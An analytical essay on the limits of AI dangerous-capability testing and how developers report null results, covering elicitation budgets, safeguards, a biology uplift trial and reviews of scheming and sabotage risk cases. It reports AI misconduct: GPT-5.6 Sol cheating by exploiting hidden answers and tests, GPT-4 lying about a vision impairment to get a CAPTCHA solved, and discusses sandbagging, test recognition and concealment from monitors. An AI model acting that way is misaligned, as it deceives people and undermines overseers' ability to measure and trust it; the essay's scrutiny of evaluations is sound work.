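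Another problem is that testers prefer tasks a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, tried to move beyond these in November 2026 by adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff thought none of the designs was useful. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

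In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that tests with clear-cut answers exaggerate what models can do. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which models handled much shorter pieces of real work than forecasts based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) had implied. If he is right, a low score on such a benchmark is more reassuring than it looks, because the model failed under favourable conditions. But it is less reassuring about misuse than about everyday office work, because an attacker can choose the tasks that models are good at and try many times.

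### How hard the testers tried

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the aim of elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in. That work might include better prompts, more computing time, or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The paper acknowledges that there is always some way to raise the score, so testers have no clear point at which to stop.

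AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other techniques. Testers can give the model tools such as a command line, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or get several copies of it to criticize each other's work. AISI cites research suggesting that such techniques can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power would.

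A model's test score can depend heavily on the tools and procedure that testers give it. In an early test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded only 5% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart describe how another team then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, which raised its success rate to 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

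Most of the recent measurements concern the budget, which testers often set in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a cyber task by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

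On *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of real-world cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 11.0% of the time with $5 spent per task and 19.2% with $10. Allowing 60 minutes instead of 30 also raised success rates substantially, while a further increase to 90 helped less.

A low token limit can keep a model below a capability threshold it would otherwise reach. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. At the higher limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Most criminals could afford that, so a developer who stops at 2 million tokens has tested only what the model would do for an attacker who spends unusually little.

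A test with a fixed token budget also tends to become less sensitive over time. AISI found that tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones did. A developer who runs the same test on every new model may therefore miss more capabilities each year. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in some tests to compare models over time, but acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

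Giving a model more tokens doesn't always improve its score. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model in the AISI study stopped improving within the usual limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that used up its 2.5 million tokens on about four-fifths of the cyber tasks it failed, yet did hardly any better with 5 million. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on a benchmark of attacks, but on a benchmark of defensive investigations the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some other models. AISI suspects that more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to test it.

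Testers can plot the score against the budget to help judge whether they have reached the model's limit. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If the score has levelled off, the testers have more reason to think they have found the limit, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on time or on the number of turns can also flatten the curve.

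Tests can also miss an ability because they include too few attempts. McFadyen and colleagues gave models five attempts at each task under each set of conditions, which is reasonable for comparing models but weak for ruling out an ability. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, five failures out of five are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, all five attempts will fail about one time in six.

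Sometimes a test gives a wrong score because its software fails. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, ran a multiple-choice test on GPT-5.4. The test allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that ran the model required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 questions. The marking software stored the error messages as answers, found a few stray letters from A to D in them, and reported a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%. Anyone who read the stored answers would have noticed this mistake. If the limit had cut short only a fifth of the answers, the error would have been harder to notice, because the model would have looked only somewhat weaker than it was.

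A more direct way to measure the sensitivity of elicitation is to hide an ability in a model and see which methods find it. Hofstätter (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, did this with models that had an ability locked behind a password or suppressed by training. Careful prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice tasks, but only fine-tuning recovered it on coding tasks. A developer who relied on prompts alone would have reported no evidence of the coding ability, even though the model had it. Abilities that nobody has deliberately hidden may be easier to bring out, but the experiment is a good reason to use fine-tuning where possible.

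### Which version, and with which safeguards

A null result applies only to the version of the model that the testers had. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, then received a newer version under the same name. The newer one completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and the other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. Anyone relying on the earlier test would have thought the model could not complete that range.

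Companies also use unreleased models internally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model estimated that the company was improving its models 1.7 times as fast as before. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, estimated about two times, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. It said its estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic appears to have already crossed it.

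Developers also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on. With them on, the model may refuse to answer a question about viruses even if it knows the answer. If testers score refusals as failures, they get the same null result whether the model lacks the capability or is only refusing to use it.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test models both with and without safeguards. Attackers can get around refusals with specially worded prompts, or use a company's own fine-tuning service to train the refusals away. They might also steal the model. If a company lets people download the model, anyone with some skill can remove its safeguards. Testers therefore need to know what the model can do without safeguards, but also how well the safeguards work, because they keep most users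 from reaching a dangerous ability. Together, the two tests have four possible results.

| With safeguards off, testers find | With safeguards on, the model reliably refuses | With safeguards on, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing dangerous | Probably safe, even as a download | Possibly safe now, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger model |
| Something dangerous | Possibly safe as a monitored online service, but not as a download | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

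Testing only with safeguards on tells a developer which column the model belongs in, but not which row.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, few companies had published results from tests both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Google published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't say how often that version still refused. Meta described some cyber tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests. Outside testers mostly had access only to the version with safeguards. That has changed somewhat. In 2026, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

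Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this has become more common.

### A trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best available models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone had to work out for themselves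 how to do five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced is not known to cause disease. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did this, and the difference was not statistically significant. A company could truthfully summarize this as "a randomised trial found no evidence that AI helps novices make viruses".

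But the trial had a poor chance of detecting such help, because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Starting from 6.6%, doubling the odds means a success rate of about 12%, and tripling them means about 17%.

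By Bayes' rule, the lack of a significant difference should change people's minds only a little. If AI doubled the odds, a trial like this would miss the effect 64% of the time. If AI did nothing, the trial would find no significant benefit about 95% of the time. Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. For a tripling, the same calculation lowers the chance from 50% to about 22%. The actual counts are a bit more informative than the lack of significance alone, because the AI group did slightly worse. Even so, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut people's chances by three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

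Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that it helps at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for caution because choosing a method late can bias researchers towards the more interesting answer. Other results also suggest that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

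The trial suggests that mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help and probably didn't make them several times more successful at a typical task. It doesn't show that AI gave no help, and it can't settle whether help of this size is dangerous. If ten people in the world could carry out an attack without AI and the 1.42 ratio held for the whole project, about fourteen could do it with AI. A bigger trial wouldn't settle whether four more attackers should count as crossing a threshold, because that depends on how the threshold is defined.

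The trial also provides little evidence about later models or more skilled users. Models often gave the participants wrong DNA sequences, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells is an obvious thing to ask about. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But in some respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

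A study published the same month found a very different result with models of about the same age. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks experts had taken. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

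The studies don't contradict each other, because answering questions about viruses and handling cells are different skills. But a developer who had run only the computer study would have reported a large effect, while one who had run only the laboratory trial would have reported none. The laboratory trial is much closer to the feared harm, but it had so few successes that it could easily have missed a doubling. A developer would have to weigh its realism against its lower sensitivity.

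### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks involved writing software, and the model cheated on them more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method that the task rules out. In one task, the model found hidden code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it submitted work containing a trick that revealed the hidden tests.

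METR then had to decide how to score those attempts.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the amount of a skilled person's work it can do rises from about a day and a half in the first row to nearly seven weeks in the last.

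All three methods have problems. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which the test can't show because the model never had to. Counting it as a success credits the model with software it didn't write. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate, so the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

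METR still had to say whether the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It concluded that the model had not, and that the model would not let companies fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement therefore rested mostly on what METR would have expected anyway, much as doctors would expect a new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one. This is reasonable for a model in a steadily improving series. It works badly if a model jumps ahead of the trend, and detecting such jumps is one of the main reasons for testing.

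More information can be lost when results are published. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to check for confidential information and didn't lead it to change any conclusions. But it says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Unlike readers of the 1990 SEAC paper on beef, METR's readers at least know who reviewed the post. METR's later report on Anthropic had a more serious problem. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

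### When the tests are informative

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can show what a model can do but can't set an upper limit on its abilities, because someone may always find a better way to use it. That is true if the limit has to be certain, but no search for harm can provide certainty, including the ultrasonic survey of the bridge. They accept that, for misuse, testers don't need to find everything a model can do, only more than an attacker could. Testers may also have advantages that an attacker lacks, such as a version without safeguards and the ability to fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart don't think current evaluations find enough, and they warn that a hostile government might outdo the testers. But a thorough test that finds no dangerous capability is good evidence that an amateur won't find one either.

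The best evidence that these tests can detect dangerous capabilities is that they have done so. Models have now completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, and the newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber tests on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices in Anthropic's own trials got notable help with acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. These results also make earlier null results more credible. If every model had failed "Cooling Tower", the range might have been impossible or broken, like the dead beacon on Flight 447. Since a later model completed it, the earlier failures probably reflected real limits in the models' abilities, at least at the budgets AISI used.

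METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the incidents OpenAI reported had been detected, because monitoring that catches small offences would probably catch serious ones too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR says it could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could therefore mean either that the model behaves well or that the monitoring has stopped working.

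Inconclusive tests can also be useful, depending on what the developer has promised to do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Under a rule like that, an inconclusive test leads to more caution, but a company that adds safeguards only when it finds evidence of danger would add none.

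## What have AI developers said about their results, and did the tests support it?

A developer still has to describe inconclusive tests, and many people will read only the one-sentence summary in the launch announcement or at the top of the system card. The details may be a hundred pages further on. The larger developers publish both, so outsiders can check the summary against the details.

### GPT-4 and its first successors

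Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, to test whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers then checked whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more and set up further copies. They also gave it separate tasks, such as a phishing attack on a particular person. Once, the model claimed to have a vision impairment and got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself.

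OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the limits of this test alongside the result. ARC had not fine-tuned the model or had access to the version OpenAI released, which could process more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a "reliable judgement" would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. Readers can therefore see how ARC tested the model and that the missing work could only have made it look more capable.

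The overview at the front of the same document is less careful. OpenAI called ARC's evaluation preliminary there and gave its conclusion as "the current model is probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own. The overview did not mention that ARC had tested only earlier versions of the model. The conclusion was very likely right, because a later model also failed at this kind of task.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on replication tasks across 100 trials, although it completed some of the substeps. OpenAI concluded that the model was "unable to robustly take autonomous actions". By the rule of three, 100 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, and at that rate somebody who tried another 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tests support OpenAI's conclusion, but not the version without "robustly" that a reader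 is likely to remember, that GPT-4o can't act autonomously.

The same arithmetic affects the other scores in that part of the card. On coding questions from OpenAI's own job interviews, GPT-4o scored 95%, but OpenAI counted a question as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the model had one attempt at each and scored 19%. With a 3% chance of solving each interview question on any one attempt, it would have scored about 95% over 100 attempts. Either scoring method can be defended, depending on whether a user can easily recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones, but the two percentages can't be compared.

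In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google described testing them on tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves. Its testers "did not find that the agents were close to succeeding on most such tasks". Reporting how close a model came is more useful than reporting only that it failed, because the next model may need only a small improvement to succeed. The word "most" may also mean that the agents came close on some tasks. On hacking challenges, Google reported that its strongest models solved various entry-level problems but struggled with problems that needed longer exploration and planning.

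### Strong scores and reassuring conclusions

AI developers could fairly easily report a null result while their models were failing most of the tests. By mid-2025 the models were passing many of them. That June, a critic who tracks AI companies' safety claims compared the conclusions published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the scores in the same reports. The companies mostly did not explain why those scores, many of which looked high, meant their models were safe.

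| Developer and risk | Conclusion | Published results | What readers weren't told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (o3) | Close to giving novices meaningful help, but not there yet | One test near its ceiling, and scores equal to or above experts' on three others | What score would count as "there" |
| Google DeepMind, biology (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | No consistent or complete help past the key bottlenecks | Six multiple-choice tests | How people score on them |
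| Anthropic, biology (Claude Sonnet 4) | Below the level that requires stricter safeguards | Many scores, often with a threshold | What most thresholds meant, and which tests decided the matter |
| OpenAI, hacking | Not successful enough at professional-level challenges | 70% on those challenges for its Deep Research system | What score would be enough |
| Anthropic, hacking (Claude Opus 4) | No catastrophic capability | One of one easy and one of three medium network challenges solved | How these results led to the conclusion |

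The critic accepted that DeepMind's scores on hacking tests were low enough to suggest safety, though DeepMind had not published what score would have led the company to a different conclusion.

OpenAI's statement about o3 is the most puzzling of these. Most readers would expect a model that matches experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems on paper to be of some use to a novice, and OpenAI gave no reason to think otherwise. OpenAI may well have been right, possibly because a model can do well on exams without being much help in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues later found that models from that period gave novices modest help at most with laboratory work, but a reader of OpenAI's report in 2025 could not have worked out this explanation.

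When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that models now scored so highly on one of its biology tests that the test could no longer rule anything out. When it released the Claude 4 models, it reported only that they were below the threshold on the same test and did not repeat the warning. Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but this shows only that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous than a model Anthropic thought might be dangerous.

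The critic also thought that the companies had not tried hard enough to bring out what the models could do. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, but METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but it did not explain why the two scores for the predecessor differed by far more than its own scores for the two models. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

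The critic described these examples as cherry-picked, because the companies had published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that a company's choice of method can greatly change a score, but not how often the companies chose poor methods.

Some readers of the analysis defended the companies. One argued that their high thresholds were reasonable because the tests left out what makes real projects hard, such as keeping track of a large body of work over a long time. In this reader's view, a model could do very well on the tests and still be of little use to a terrorist. This may be true, and it would explain several rows of the table. But a company that relied on this argument would have to say so and admit that it could no longer judge from passing scores whether a model was safe. Another reader, who was using Sonnet 4 to look for software flaws, said the official hacking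 scores were too low and that the model could find flaws unknown to the software's makers.

A missing explanation isn't evidence that a company meant to mislead. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of a test about biological weapons, and some of their unexplained choices may be sound, as the critic acknowledged. The critic did call the reports misleading, but a report can mislead unintentionally if readers would conclude more from it than the published scores could support.

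DeepMind's summary in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) contains more warnings than its headline conclusion suggests. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any of the capability thresholds it calls "critical capability levels" in weapons, hacking, AI research or deception, but added in the next sentence that the model "showed some ability in all four areas". On the AI research tasks, the model's average was below that of human experts, but twice its best attempt beat the best expert's solution. DeepMind also reported that the model was significantly more useful for hacking, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

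A researcher can run a model many times and keep the best result, so a model's best attempts may be more informative than its average for judging whether AI could speed up AI research. DeepMind's statement about the threshold was still accurate, assuming it had defined the threshold by typical performance. The full summary gives readers reason to worry about the next model, which a headline such as "Gemini passes its safety tests" would not.

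### From "it can't" to "we can't rule it out"

In 2025 the companies changed their claims about biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records warnings that year from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or hacking capabilities in their models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also came to say that its best model might have dangerous biological capabilities. All four companies were more concerned about their models helping extremists, who might lack expertise, than about their models helping governments, which have their own scientists.

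Test results became less conclusive as models' scores rose. Most of the tests were easier than causing the harm itself, so a model that failed them almost certainly could not do the harmful thing, but passing was much weaker evidence that it could. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that 95% of models with that ability would pass a virology exam, as would 30% of models without it. If the model fails the exam, the probability falls to under 2%, and the company can fairly say that the model lacks the ability. If it passes, the probability rises to about 44%, and the company could not honestly report either that the model has the ability or that it lacks it.

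So a company could move from "lacks the capability" to "cannot rule it out" because it had lost the evidence that its model was harmless, without discovering that the model was dangerous. Anthropic did have some evidence that Opus 4 might be dangerous, from its own trials with novices. Its policy also required stricter safeguards whenever it could not rule out a dangerous capability.

"We cannot rule it out" is more honest than an unsupported "it can't", but it leaves out almost as much. A company could truthfully say it about a risk it puts at 1% or at 60%. Some readers will take it as an admission that the model is dangerous, and others as a phrase that lawyers insisted on. Unlike "no evidence of harm", it doesn't imply that a thorough search found nothing.

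The change also moved the burden of proof to the safeguards. Once a company accepts that its model might help a bioterrorist, it has to show that its filters would stop him from getting that help online and that he could not steal the model and run it himself. Both are claims that nobody will get through, and like claims that a model is harmless, they depend on a thorough search. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a public competition in which people found over 60,000 ways around the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems. Most of those guardrails probably protected against lesser harms than biological weapons, but the number is a reason to distrust a company that tried a few dozen attacks and found none that worked.

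Some companies supported these new claims better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly outlined how their filters worked and gave reasonable evidence that the filters were hard to bypass. DeepMind gave almost no information. xAI reported that its model answered almost no harmful requests, even when users tried to trick it, but the model answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. xAI may have meant its safeguards to be narrower than its wording suggested.

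Anthropic claimed to be well protected against theft by most attackers, including organised criminals. However, its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the computers that run the model. Anthropic added this exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard. The reason may have been practical, since it is very hard to protect a model from its own engineers. But hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so the exclusion also weakened the claim about criminals.

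### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

AI safety researchers use "scheming" for a model covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. The argument ran as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as knowing how its developers monitor it.
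2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

DeepMind's scheming inability safety case is much more explicit than "we found no evidence of scheming", so critics can see which step to challenge. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it over three months, using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests but found problems with both premises.

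They argued that a model would not need exceptional stealth to cause enormous damage, and cited accidents that people caused without trying to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case one bad change got past ordinary controls. If a mistake can do this, a model could presumably do it on purpose with only ordinary skill at concealment.

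CrowdStrike is the better of the two examples. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, so Knight Capital's loss would not qualify. They had to define the term themselves because DeepMind had not specified how much harm counted as severe.

They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini was poor at the particular stealth tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim DeepMind's conclusion depended on, that the model lacked the stealth that matters in actual use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness.

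Barrett and colleagues did not put numbers on these judgements, because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been subjective. They also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The argument would not stay valid for long, since situational awareness makes a model more useful and developers are trying to increase it.

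How much this counts against DeepMind depends on what the safety case was for. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is a demanding test for a research paper. DeepMind only clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the whole field being immature. Even so, a reader who saw only the main claim would have thought DeepMind had much stronger evidence than it did.

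### Two reviews of "very low" risk

METR has had more access to the companies it reviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work or otherwise cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also judged several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

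METR's agreement therefore rested partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A null result from a few weeks of public use also has limits, because such use would reveal a model that misbehaved often but probably not one that misbehaved only in rare and valuable situations.

Anthropic also said there was a "very low" risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had seen material that Anthropic had not made public, so confidentiality alone does not explain the missing support. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high.

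Anthropic used the same two words for both conclusions, so only people who read the reviews would know that METR found one much better supported than the other.

### "Moderate confidence" in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. It called the model its best-aligned to date, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as Anthropic intended. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* points out that Anthropic also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The two claims are compatible because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it rarely does.

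Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also reported that it had not observed any evidence of "coherent misaligned goals", meaning stable aims of the model's own that conflict with what its developers want. It listed possible explanations for that result. The model might have no hidden dangerous tendencies, it might have such tendencies but have concealed them during testing, or it might have them but the tests had never created the conditions that would bring them out.

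Anthropic was "moderately confident" that concealment was unlikely, because in other tests Mythos Preview had seemed unable to keep secrets or reason invisibly well enough to avoid detection across so many situations. To reduce the chance that the tests had missed the conditions that would bring out harmful behavior, the company had included records of its employees' real work with the model, which probably contained opportunities for every kind of harm it was worried about. It admitted that narrow tendencies, such as one planted by tampering with the training data, would be especially hard to find. Overall, it had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the harms.

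Anthropic argued that its search would probably have found the danger. Few no-evidence statements come with this much explanation, and listeners usually have to assume that the search would have found a danger. Most of the disagreement has been about whether Anthropic's search was that good.

One objection is that models may behave well because they detect a test. Transformer reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural tests, Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity found signs that Mythos Preview had recognised a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Anthropic had already argued that this did not significantly undermine its conclusion, because much of its evidence came from real use and because the model did not misbehave more when researchers altered its internal activity to make tests seem more realistic. That answer is reasonable, but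 it works better for everyday misbehaviour than for rare situations that had not yet come up in real use.

Transformer also called one of Anthropic's arguments weak. The argument was that earlier Claude models had been widely used without showing harmful aims of their own, and that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview in a similar way. But the new model was a bigger step up in ability than previous releases, and Anthropic had said it was giving the argument less weight for that reason.

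The argument has a weakness that neither Transformer nor Anthropic's summary discusses at length. Anthropic estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely such an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring. Its summary table rates every protection against the six kinds of harm it considered as moderate or weak. Several moderate protections can together make the risk very low if they fail independently. For example, if there is a 10% chance of an attempt and a 10% chance that monitoring misses it, the combined risk is 1%.

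These protections are not fully independent, though. Anthropic's confidence that Mythos Preview had not hidden bad tendencies, and its confidence in monitors it knew had gaps, both depended on the model being poor at concealment. If the model were much better at concealment than the tests suggested, both protections would weaken. Anthropic did find that it was better than its predecessors at keeping some things out of its visible reasoning. Anthropic also found that fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses involved dishonesty about its misbehaviour or attempts to hide it, but this figure covers only what an automated monitor could detect.

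In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's view of the model for the time being, but said he was not as confident as Anthropic and was "getting less confident fast". He thought Anthropic had generally been careful to claim only that it had observed good behaviour, not that the model was aligned.

Another dispute was about a sentence in the report's introduction, where Anthropic wrote that it needed to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low and that it believed there was an achievable path. A critic objected that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had such a path if AI progressed as quickly as Anthropic expected, and he understood that many Anthropic employees didn't believe there was one either. Someone from Anthropic replied that the sentence was only about the failures the company had found in Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, Anthropic changed the text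 to say so and recorded the change at the front of the report.

The evidence in the report had not changed, and it had never supported the broader reading. The original wording misled at least one expert reader, but the correction took only three days because Anthropic had published enough for him to object to. Ministers called the risk from BSE "remote" for years without clearing up a similar ambiguity.

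### Thresholds not reached

Anthropic's policy has a threshold called CB-1 for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

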